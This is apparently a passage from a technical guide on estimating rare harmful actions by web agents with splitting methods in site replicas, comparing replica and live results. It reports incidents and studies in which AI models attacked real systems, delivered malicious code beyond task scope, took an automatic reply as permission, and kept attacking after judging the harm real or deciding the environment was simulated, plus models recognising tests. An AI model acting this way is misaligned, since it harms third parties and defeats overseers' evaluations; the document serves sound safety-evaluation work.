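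A safer rule is to fix both the number of repeats and the number of allowed extensions in advance. For example, the evaluator could plan ten repeats and double the total if the standard error exceeds 25% of the mean or if one repeat supplies more than half of the sum. Every repeat stays in the average. In the worked example, the largest repeat supplies only 28% of the sum, but the standard error is 27% of the mean, so the evaluator runs another ten.

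Yang and colleagues warn that a limited number of repeats can miss the rare, large errors that dominate the variance, so they report the error that 95% of repetitions stay within. This measure works for checking a method against known probabilities. Someone estimating an unknown probability can calculate the measure for the more common event used to test the score, and report it beside the standard error.

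Almost all of the variation arises at the first level, where the administrator's credential appears about once in 1,000 runs, so reallocating the runs would reduce the error more than further repeats would. The evaluator could start 18,000 runs at the first level and 1,000 at each later level, and give half of the copies to a separate group of runs that have an administrator's credential. The relative error would be about 23% with 21,000 runs, while the original design would need about 14 repeats, or 56,000 runs, to match that. Because the first results inspired this design, the evaluator needs a completely new set of runs to test it and should report the ten earlier estimates beside the new one.

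More starting runs also tighten the upper limit on the probability of harm that skips the levels. None of the 10,000 starting runs changed another company's record before finding a credential, but this only puts the probability of such a direct change below about 30 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. That limit is about four times the combined estimate of 7.3 in 100,000, and running more copies at the later levels would not lower it. Lowering it to 3 in 100,000 would take 100,000 starting runs with no direct changes.

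## How behaviour in replicas differs from behaviour on the open internet

A splitting estimate applies to the replica, however carefully it is run, and two gaps separate the replica from the open internet. The environment gap covers uncopied sites and targets, missing people and other agents, different defences, and outdated pages. The behaviour gap arises when the agent acts differently because of what it believes about its surroundings. It may think that the replica is a test, or that a real system is part of one. Adding a missing page narrows the environment gap, but an agent that suspects a test can behave unusually even in a perfect copy.

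### Copied and live websites

The most direct way to measure the environment gap is to run the same agents on a copied site and on the original. *WebHarbor* notes that live sites change their content, restrict access by region and try to detect bots. A replica usually does none of this. Part of any difference in scores may also come from where the evaluator runs the agent, because a shop that blocks a browser in a data centre may admit the same agent on a customer's laptop. Even scores on live sites may therefore differ from the results customers would get.

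Scores on replicas and live sites can't measure the gap between the two when the tasks also differ. WebOperator, the agent with checked replay, solved a larger share of its live tasks than of WebArena's self-hosted ones, but this could be because the tasks were different rather than because live sites are easier.

Grading can distort the comparison too. In a replica, the evaluator can check the database, while on a live site a judge usually has to go by what appeared on the screen. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained agents on web pages invented by a language model, then ran four versions in a real browser on 150 tasks, three times each. The evaluators served the pages themselves, so this was only a step towards the live web. The judge accepted 7.5% to 10.4% of the runs that failed a strict check. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks in a replica according to the database, and a judge who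 accepts one failure in ten reports 50% on the live site. The true live rate is then 44%, so the gap between the replica and the live site is 16 points instead of 10.

Detecting a small gap also takes many tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 22 combinations of model and software on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The best combination solved 42.3%. At that success rate, two independent scores on 300 tasks can differ by about eight points through chance alone, so comparing them could easily miss a real gap of four or five points. The software around the model matters as well. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 40.0% of the tasks with one agent program and 36.7% with another.

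Cached pages are a poorer substitute for live sites than working replicas are. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduced Online-Mind2Web, objects that an agent on cached pages can't explore beyond the route that someone recorded. *WebCanvas* (2024) moved such tasks to live sites and defined 2,439 intermediate checks for 542 of them, but *An Illusion of Progress?* points out that these checks can stop working when a site changes. If an evaluator used them as splitting levels, a site change might lower the pass rate even though the agent's behaviour hadn't changed.

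Replica builders can remove some known differences. *WebForge* adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays, which cleaner replicas leave out. These additions make ordinary browsing more realistic, but they don't include the rare states that a run passes through before it causes harm.

Success on ordinary tasks is only indirect evidence about harm, because the same gap in success between a replica and the live site can make the replica's estimate of harm too high or too low. Suppose an agent completes its task in 70% of runs in the replica and 55% of runs on the live site. If the harm is a mistake that occurs in one completed run in 10,000, the replica estimate is 27% too high. If the harm instead occurs in one failed run in 1,000, when the agent looks for a way around the obstacle, the replica estimate is a third too low.

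The comparisons also provide the least evidence about the places where most serious harm would happen. According to *WebHarbor*, live-web benchmarks rarely cover tasks that require a login. Payments, permission changes and deletions nearly always require a login.

### Tests that reached the live internet

Evidence about harmful actions on live systems comes mainly from accidents. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with open internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, 10 of the 122 runs (8%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14%) contained unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

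This figure is not a rate for deployed agents. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. OpenAI adds that the agents were not explicitly told how they could use the open internet.

The overall figure also combines two models with different rates. Such actions occurred in nine of 43 runs (21%) with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of 35 (3%) with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% interval assumes that the runs were independent, but one agent left messages and accounts on a public site, and later agents found and used them. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the interval. Copies of a run that share an account interfere with one another in the same way, although the evaluators started these runs separately.

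AISI then fully simulated this kind of incident. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had language models write every response the agent received. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rate of these attacks as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The difference between 29.2% and 8% does not show that simulation makes agents three or four times as dangerous, or that Astra is that much worse than the models tested in July.

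| | July tests with internet access | Simulated test of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, mostly Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| Event counted | Any unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | An attempt to deliver malicious code to a project outside the task's scope |
| Tasks | One challenge, on two simulated networks | 100 scenarios written to make the behaviour likely |
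| Starting point | The task as set | Mostly partway through, after a record of failed attempts |
| Responses from outside services | Real | Written by a language model |
| Filters against cyber misuse | Off | Off |

The starting point matters most for splitting. In most scenarios, Astra began with a summary of earlier work in which every attempt had failed. That summary is a hand-made prefix, so 29.2% is closer to a pass rate from a late level than to a probability per complete run. If only one ordinary run in ten reached a state like this, and no other run led to the event, the probability per run would be 2.9%.

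The wording of the task mattered almost as much. On the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early tests, Astra attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs. When Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the task saying that anything not listed was out of scope, the count fell to 4 of 49. If a replica words the agent's limits differently from the deployed system, that difference alone could make the estimated attack rate wrong by a factor of six.

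Comparing one model at a time removes only one of these problems. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the simulated scenarios with eight models. Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The corresponding rates for the broader event in July were 21% and 3%. Mythos 5 had the higher rate in both cases, but AISI wrote the scenarios after the incident and modelled them on it. The agreement is therefore reassuring about the simulation's design, but it is not an independent prediction of live behaviour.

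Even the ranking of two models can change between tests. GPT-6 Astra ranked as more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulation, but OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. Both results may be correct, because they concern different tasks. An evaluator who wants to know whether an office agent will delete records should give more weight to the workplace tests, though in those tests OpenAI is judging its own product.

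*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Anthropic's models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The tests were supposed to be sealed off, and the prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

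Six in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000, roughly 1/1,900 of AISI's figure. The denominators probably explain much of that difference. Anthropic counted a very wide range of runs that might have reached the internet, while AISI deliberately gave internet access to all 122 of its runs. Neither fraction is the probability that an agent misbehaves once it has found a real system. But the disclosure shows why an evaluator should run the acceptance test for network isolation before the first estimate.

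### People, targets and defences

A simulated operator can be far more permissive than a real one. On the ten selected scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, and each time an automatic reply told it to proceed using its best judgement. It took this as permission in 44% of runs. A person who read the request might have refused, and the attack might have ended there. In that case, the simulated attack rate is too high for a deployed agent with an attentive operator. If the deployed agent also runs unattended and gets the same automatic reply, the replica is accurate in this respect.

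Other people can stop harm even when nobody supervises the agent. In July, the maintainer of a real software project noticed that a proposed change was malicious and rejected it. A simulated maintainer who approves changes too easily would turn such an attempt into a completed attack. Leaving defenders out of a replica therefore inflates estimates of completed harm but has much less effect on estimates of first attempts.

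Leaving potential victims out of a replica has the opposite effect, because the evaluator misses any harm to them. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that the model had no information about. A replica built around the model's intended target would not have included that company. Replicas also leave out other agents unless someone adds them. The July agents that reused accounts left by an earlier run could not have done so in an isolated replica.

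A dead button in a replica can raise the estimate by making the agent look for a workaround. The incidents are some evidence of this. In two of the three Anthropic cases, the model turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push agents towards this kind of behaviour, although some July agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

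AISI's newer tests show that the defences in a single replica can be stronger than real ones in some respects and weaker in others. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with automated protection on its machines. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. No security team was watching, and no person or AI system responded to alerts. The median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which would have given a real team time to notice something. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

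These differences make the attack easier in the replica. Zero Energy was also small, with no real users, cloud services or forgotten systems of the kind that accumulate in an old company network, so real networks may offer more ways in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. For a splitting estimate, the sign of the error at each level depends on which of these differences affects that step.

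### Agents that recognise a test

An agent can recognise a test in two ways, with opposite effects. If it concludes that its surroundings are simulated, it may think its actions can't hurt anyone and become less careful, which Järviniemi and colleagues expect to make harm look too common. If it concludes that someone is testing its conduct, it may behave better than it otherwise would, which they expect to make harm look too rare.

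They searched the models' written reasoning in the 100 simulated scenarios for statements that the results of the models' own actions were fabricated.

| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
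| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

The table shows no simple relation between how often a model attacked and how often it said that its results were fabricated. Mythos 5 attacked most often and rarely said this. Simulation awareness is a serious difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, so Järviniemi and colleagues left that model out of their closer study of the July incident.

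The case for a large effect rests mainly on the newer Anthropic models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of its conduct) in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models did so much more often, and they almost never attacked. They may be better behaved or better at recognising the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much each contributes. If recognition explains most of the fall in attacks, the simulated rates of 0% and 0.3% are weak evidence of what these models would do on a live site.

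GPT-6 Astra sometimes explained its attacks by saying the environment was simulated. Souly and colleagues think this may have contributed to its high attack rate, but say the model may also have been justifying a choice it had made for other reasons. Only some of the flaws it pointed out in the simulation were real. In one case, it called a 64-character code fake because it had counted 63 characters.

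The best evidence for a small effect comes from an experiment that changed how real the target looked. Järviniemi and colleagues started from the state of Mythos 5's most serious July run just before the model attacked. When a long run fills the model's context, the software replaces the earlier text with a summary. They edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses, and separately asked it about its situation.

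After about four edits, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its actions didn't change. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition changed Mythos 5's behaviour much more than evidence that the target was real.

The experiment is limited as a test of realism because it starts at a point where the model was about to attack. The probability that it would continue was therefore already close to one, and the same information might have had more influence earlier. The responses were also simulated, and the model may have noticed. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that a more realistic replica would bring the rate close to the live rate.

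It also shows that an evaluator can't measure the behaviour gap by asking the agent what it thinks. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. Measured awareness also depends heavily on the method. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the test was for, it identified alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time.

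A model may also recognise a test without writing this down, which is the subject of *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). How much such awareness changes behaviour is unsettled, judging by the titles of two works it cites. According to one, evaluation awareness has a "limited effect on behaviour", while according to the other, verbalised awareness "inflates measured safety". Both may be true for different models and tasks, so an evaluator shouldn't apply one model's correction to another.

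Making a test look realistic is difficult, and some ways of doing it could bias a splitting estimate. In an April 2026 experiment by AISI, an agent in a sandbox worked out which organisation was running it, who one of its operators was, and part of the history of its research, despite the initial countermeasures. In the simulated attack scenarios, AISI let the simulator go back and replace a response when the agent had noticed an error in it. This improves the conversation, but if the simulator keeps replacing a response until the agent stops objecting, it selects runs according to the agent's reactions, and the surviving runs may differ from ordinary ones.

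Starting a simulation from real tasks leaves fewer signs of an invented scenario, but the consequences of the agent's actions are still simulated. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, as part of the evidence that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Williams and colleagues found that a model could barely tell their simulated endings from real ones, but that model only compared finished transcripts, while an agent can investigate anything suspicious during the run.

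Agents can also mistake live systems for simulations. When Mythos 5 reached the internet in Anthropic's test, it noted that its plan would be unacceptable if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that the environment was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and continued anyway. An unreleased Anthropic model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The three situations were different, so they can't be used to compare the models, but they show that agents on live systems don't always act as if the consequences are real.

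### Which way the estimate moves

Suppose each run has one of three beliefs throughout. If a share a_b of runs hold belief b and cause harm with probability h_b, the overall probability is

$$p = \sum_b a_b h_b$$

In this invented example, an agent passes each of four levels with probability 0.1 if it thinks everything is real and 0.2 if it thinks it is in a harmless simulation. It never causes harm if it thinks someone is testing its conduct.

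| What the agent believes | Harmful runs per 10,000 | Share of runs in the replica | Share of runs on live sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is real | 1 | 60% | 99% |
| This is a harmless simulation | 16 | 10% | 1% |
| Someone is testing its conduct | 0 | 30% | 0% |

In the replica, 2.2 of every 10,000 runs are harmful, compared with 1.15 on the live sites, so the replica estimate is nearly twice the true rate. The agent assumes it is in a harmless simulation in 10% of replica runs, and these account for 73% of the harmful ones. If it had treated everything as real in those runs, the replica estimate would be 0.7 per 10,000, about 40% below the true rate.

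Splitting gives an agent's beliefs about whether its environment is real more influence over the sample. A copied transcript includes whatever the agent has concluded about its surroundings, and every descendant run starts from that conclusion. How common these beliefs are can also change as runs continue. Mythos 5 said more often that its target was simulated as it got further into the task. Correct weights make the estimate right for the replica, but they don't correct for a belief that would be less common on live sites.

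Test awareness can also bias the estimate heavily even when few runs mention a test. Suppose every agent takes the replica as real until the last level, which only one ordinary run in 1,000 reaches. There, an unconvincing production server makes nine out of ten agents recognise the test and stop. The estimate is then ten times too low, but fewer than one ordinary run in 1,000 shows any sign of awareness. The evaluator therefore has to measure awareness separately at each level, especially in rare states, where replicas are usually least realistic.

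Differences in the environment make the estimate too low when the replica lacks routes, victims or other agents that contribute to harm, and too high when it lacks people and defences that would prevent harm. Differences in agents' behaviour make the estimate too high when agents think their actions in the replica are harmless, and too low when they behave well because they suspect a test. These errors can cancel out. For example, if missing defenders triple the estimate and suspicion of a test cuts it to a third, the estimate is correct by accident, and adding realistic defenders would then reduce it to a third of the true value.

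## Checking and correcting a replica estimate with live data

A replica estimate is the product of several pass rates, so their errors multiply too. If each of four pass rates is too low by a factor of 1.5, the product is too low by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5. For the product to be within a factor of two of the live probability, each rate would have to be within a factor of 1.19 of its live value.

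Errors in random directions distort the estimate less. If each rate is equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low, independently of the others, the four errors cancel completely in three cases out of eight and reach the full factor of 5 in one out of eight. But a single cause, such as a security team missing from the replica or an agent that suspects a test, can push the rates at several levels in the same direction.

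Crude Monte Carlo in the same replica would converge to the same wrong number, so splitting doesn't cause this error. Splitting also gives the evaluator a separate estimate for each level, and some of those estimates can be compared with data from the live service.

A factor of 1.5 is realistic. In their main study, Williams and colleagues predicted how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave in 20 ways, partly in hindsight, and compared the predictions with the rates OpenAI measured after release. With recent data, the predictions were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, although each concerned only a single response. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most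 of the error to differences between the test environment and the real one.

### Measuring the harmless levels live

In the supplier-records example, the agent reaches the first level when it finds a credential it was not given. Stopping the run there does no damage, so with the accounting service's permission, the evaluator can run the agent on the real service. The evaluator ends each run as soon as a credential enters the agent's context and has the credential's owner change it afterwards.

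Suppose 90 of 500 live runs reach the level. That is 18%, compared with 12% in the replica, and the gap of about three standard errors is too large to blame on chance. Substituting the live rate gives

$$\hat p = 0.18 \times 0.08 \times 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.000144$$

so the estimate rises from 9.6 to 14.4 in 100,000. The same substitution moves the mean of the ten repeats from 7.3 to about 11. The live rate has a relative error of about 10%, which adds little to the error the estimate already had.

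Correcting one level can also make the estimate worse if that level's error was offsetting an error at another level. Williams and colleagues saw two sources of error in their predictions partly cancel in this way.

Substitution also requires live and replica runs to be in similar states when they reach the level. The live probability of harm is the rate at which live runs reach the first level, multiplied by their average continuation probability from there. The evaluator has measured only the rate. Suppose the extra credentials on the real service are old passwords that no longer work. The runs that find them don't lead to harm, and the true probability is still 9.6 in 100,000.

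Or suppose 3 of the 90 live runs found an administrator's credential, compared with 1 of 120 in the replica. In the original estimate, a run with an administrator's credential caused harm with probability 0.085, and a run with a clerk's credential with probability 0.00012. If the live shares are accurate, the true figure is about 53 in 100,000, nearly four times the corrected estimate. A simple comparison of the two groups would probably not detect this difference, because at least three of the four administrator runs would be live about one time in five by chance alone.

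In a better test, the evaluator uses the transcripts of the 90 live runs to reconstruct their states in the replica, then continues the runs through the remaining levels by splitting. The evaluator continues the replica's own 120 survivors in the same way. If the two groups end in harm at clearly different rates, their states differ, and the evaluator should use the live group's figure. That figure depends only on the replica responding as the real service would, not on the two groups' states being similar.

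Williams and colleagues separated their errors in much the same way. They kept the model and test environment fixed and changed only which earlier model's conversations the model continued. With a perfect test environment, their largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the starting states mattered less than the test environment.

In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how the starting state affects an agent's behavior. One agent began a task in a sandbox, and a second took over its workspace. The second agent broke the sandbox's rules in 11.5% of these relays, compared with 17.8% of runs from a clean workspace and just under 12% of runs from a snapshot of the handover. Both agents ran only in the sandbox, so the result supports rebuilding the state carefully but doesn't show how well a rebuilt state stands in for a live one.

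Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on the error from an imperfect restart. If a share m of runs reach a level, and the probability of any outcome after a restart there differs from its live value by at most γ, the estimated probability of harm shifts by at most γm. In the replica, 48 in 100,000 runs gain write access, so with γ at 0.1 the estimate shifts by at most 4.8 in 100,000. At the first level, where m is 0.12, the same γ allows a shift of 1,200 in 100,000. The limit is therefore useful at levels close to the harm but too loose to help at early levels, where live measurement is easiest.

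### Intercepting the harmful action

Logging in with someone else's credential is already a breach, so a live check of the second level has to stop the run just before the login. The evaluator routes the agent's traffic through a proxy that detects the login request, blocks it and counts it as an attempt. The proxy in ClawBench, the benchmark on 144 live platforms, identifies a request by its address, type and required fields, and saves its contents so that the evaluator can check whose account the agent was trying to open.

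The replica's pass rate of 0.08 counts successful logins, not attempts. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 replica copies tried to log in and 80 succeeded. The live attempt rate should then be compared with the replica's attempt rate of 10%. If 9 of the 90 live runs try to log in, the two rates agree, but the 95% interval for the live rate runs from about 5% to 18%, so the replica's rate could still be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5.

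Cutting the run short also prevents the evaluator from learning what would have happened next, such as whether the service would have refused the login, or whether the agent would have reported its mistake or done something worse. Even when the blocked action is the final harm, the estimate misses any second harm later in the run and any failed attempt that the agent would have repeated by another route.

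Where the run is cut off also matters. In ClawBench, Zhang and colleagues found that six of eight models often reached the final confirmation step and then never sent the request. Ending runs at the confirmation page would wrongly count these as attempts, so the proxy should wait for the request before ending the run.

The agent also shouldn't know about the proxy. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent in its prompt that a safety gate was checking its actions, more runs aborted than predicted from records of runs without that notice.

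Interception makes live tests safer but doesn't make rare states more common. With the live rate for the first level and the replica's rates for the rest, the evaluator can expect to need the following numbers of runs:

| Level | Share of live runs that would reach it | Live runs needed for 100 that do |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a credential it was not given | 18% | 560 |
| Logs in with it | 1.44% | 6,900 |
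| Gains write access outside the task | 0.072% | 139,000 |
| Changes another company's records | 0.0144% | 694,000 |

A hundred runs give a relative error of about 10%. Measuring the first level live is feasible, and measuring the second may be feasible for a large developer. Beyond the second level, live measurement is crude Monte Carlo, and runs on a real service can't continue past the login.

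### Pairing live and replica runs

If some merge requests are more likely than others to lead the agent to a credential, the evaluator can get more from each live run by running the same request in the replica. Let F_i be 1 if the live run on request i reaches the level and 0 if it doesn't, and let G_i be the replica's result for the same request. The evaluator has n such pairs and k further replica results G′_j on requests drawn from the same distribution. The corrected estimate of the live rate is

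$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i-\beta G_i\right)+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j$$

The two replica terms cancel on average, so the estimate is right on average for any fixed weight β, however poor the replica is. Its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)-2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)}{n}+\frac{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)}{k}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best weight and the variance that results from it:

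$$\beta=\frac{k}{n+k}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{n+k}\,\rho^2\right)$$

Here ρ is the correlation between live and replica results. With many replica runs and ρ = 0.5, the variance falls by a quarter.

This is called the method of control variates. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a closely related framework whose confidence intervals are valid whatever the quality of the predictions. In its simplest form, β is 1 and the estimate is the replica's average plus the average difference between the paired results. In the supplier example, that would be 12% plus 6 percentage points, or 18%.

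Engineers already correct simulators of cars and robots this way. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) pairs real drives with simulations of the same scenarios, and reports needing significantly fewer real drives to reach a given precision. It also trains a model to predict the real result from the simulated one, which can raise the correlation, but the pairs used for training can't also enter the estimate. For robot arms, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of physical trials needed by 20 to 25%, but also describes a case where the simulator was too far from reality to save any. An earlier paper on automated vehicles, *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022), fits separate weights for different groups of traffic scenarios. An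 agent evaluator could similarly fit one β for each type of request.

Savings for agents will probably be smaller, because two runs of the same request can differ even in a perfect replica. Suppose half the merge requests lead to a credential 34% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. The outcomes of one live run and one replica run of the same request then have a correlation of only 0.17, so 500 live runs are worth about 515. If the evaluator runs each request many times in the replica and uses the average as G, the correlation rises to 0.42 and the 500 live runs are worth about 605. The extra runs are worth doing because they all happen in the replica.

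Both halves of a pair also need the same test for success, or part of the measured gap will come from the grading. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed simulated smart-home agent scenarios on physical devices. Within a single run, the agent's task completion, the device's reported state, the visible effect and the settled outcome could all disagree.

Pairing helps with common levels but hardly at all with the final harm. If one request in ten leads to harm with probability 0.001 and the others never do, even a perfect replica reduces the number of live runs needed by less than 0.1%. With the supplier example's probabilities, almost nine in ten sets of 500 pairs contain no harm on either side. Every difference is then zero, so with β at 1 the formula returns the replica's estimate unchanged, and the correction's error wrongly appears to be zero. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered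 Inference* (2026) finds its formulas unreliable below about 20 labelled samples, and here there are enough pairs but too few harmful runs. The intervals of Badithela and colleagues avoid this false certainty by allowing for outcomes that haven't appeared yet, but they would be far wider than the estimate itself. Luo and colleagues say that rare extremes are not their focus.

### What a clean live record rules out

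The upper limit of roughly 3/N after N harmless runs applies to live runs too. If the true probability is p, the chance that N independent runs are all harmless is (1−p)^N. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

If 3,000 live runs are all harmless, the upper limit on the rate of harm is about 1 in 1,000. To rule out the corrected estimate of 14.4 in 100,000, about 21,000 live runs would be needed, all harmless.

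The 3,000 runs are therefore consistent with the estimate but support it only weakly. They rule out a live probability more than seven times as high. The chance of seeing no harm is 65% if the estimate is right and 12% if the live probability is five times as high, so this result favours the estimate over that alternative by about 5.6 to 1.

One harmful run among the 3,000 would barely distinguish the estimate from the higher figure, because they predict 0.4 and 2.2 harmful runs respectively. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works out when a single failure favours the safer of two hypotheses, as this one slightly would. It adds that a reproducible harmful result can settle a question that a clean record cannot, presumably whether the harm is possible at all. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the Clopper–Pearson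 interval, the standard exact interval for such counts, has a lower limit of zero when no harm has occurred.

The limit holds only for runs like those the evaluator counted. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) discusses rules that let an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Ten clean trials are consistent with failure rates of up to 26%, and they measure failures under human review, while the operator needs the rate without review. The guarantee also fails if the evaluator restarts the count after every harmful run until 3,000 clean runs occur in a row, because a long enough test will eventually produce such a streak.

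These runs have to continue to their natural end, because if the proxy stops a run at the login, we can't observe what would have followed. If the estimate is right, 3,000 such runs carry a 35% chance of at least one attempt to change another company's records, a risk that would be hard to justify just for a test. A limited release to consenting customers produces such runs anyway, and the proxy can block the final change while the attempt still counts as harm.

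### Harms the replica cannot contain

Suppose the real accounting service has a bulk-import page that can overwrite another company's records, and the replica doesn't. No replica run can cause harm this way, so the import contributes nothing to the estimate. Raising the first pass rate from 12% to 18% leaves that contribution at zero. A proxy written for the ordinary merge request may let the import through. The paired estimate includes the import on average, but only through the live runs in which it happens. If it happens in one live run in 10,000, about 95% of experiments with 500 pairs would contain no such run.

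The zero-event limit also covers the missing route, provided the check for harm would detect it. But it only puts the combined probability of all routes below 1 in 1,000, which doesn't determine how much to add to the estimate.

A replica can hide a route by accident. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports that, in its own sandbox for business agents, a broad search always returned the 50 most compliant records, so the agent could never reach the records it was supposed to leave alone. The researchers found this fault by deliberately looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent, not through a failing test. They had to discard 51 runs because of this and three other silent faults.

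Other replicas omit parts of the real environment by design. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulator for customer-service agents in which tools that change data return invented responses, and states that this leaves side effects and lasting changes untested. A harm that builds up in the company's real records therefore can't appear in the simulator.

The evaluator can at least put an upper limit on the probability that the next live run will show a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate this limit. Evaluators can check the limit after every run and stop as soon as it is low enough, without losing the guarantee. The runs must come from the same mix of tasks as deployment, or from one that differs in a known and limited way.

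The method needed an average of about 3,000 recorded sessions of real coding agents to certify that fewer than one in ten sessions would bring a new kind of failure. That bound is far too coarse for a harm with a probability of one in 10,000. The new failures are more useful, since each may point to a page or permission that the replica lacks. The evaluator should then add the missing part and rerun the estimate, because no correction factor can replace it.

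### What a report should state

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that any claim about an agent should carry a description of the environment behind it. For a splitting estimate, that description should be specific enough for a reader to tell when the number no longer applies. For the supplier example, it could look like this:

| Item | Supplier example |
|---|---|
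| Event | The agent changes a row that carries another company's number, even if it later reverses the change |
| Tasks and system | One of 200 merge requests at random; fixed model version, prompt, tools and temperature; at most 60 actions |
| State not copied | The service's support desk and fraud checks, and the staff of other companies |
| Estimate and statistical interval | 11 in 100,000, from ten repeats and the live first level; 95% interval roughly 4 to 18 |
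| Transfer range | 3 to 37 in 100,000, if each of the other three pass rates is within a factor of 1.5 of its live value |
| Live check | No harm in 3,000 live runs, which puts the total below about 100 in 100,000 |
| Conditions that void the estimate | A new model version, prompt or tool; a change to the service's permissions; a live first-level rate well outside 15% to 21%; any harmful route missing from the replica |

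The report should keep the statistical interval and the transfer range on separate lines. More replica runs would narrow the interval, which comes from the spread of the repeats, but not the transfer range, which comes from an argument about how closely the replica matches the service. With only ten skewed estimates, the upper end of the interval is probably too low. The report should give the argument for the transfer range in full, including why the evaluator chose 1.5, so that a reader who thinks 2 is more realistic can widen the range to between 1 and 88 in 100,000.
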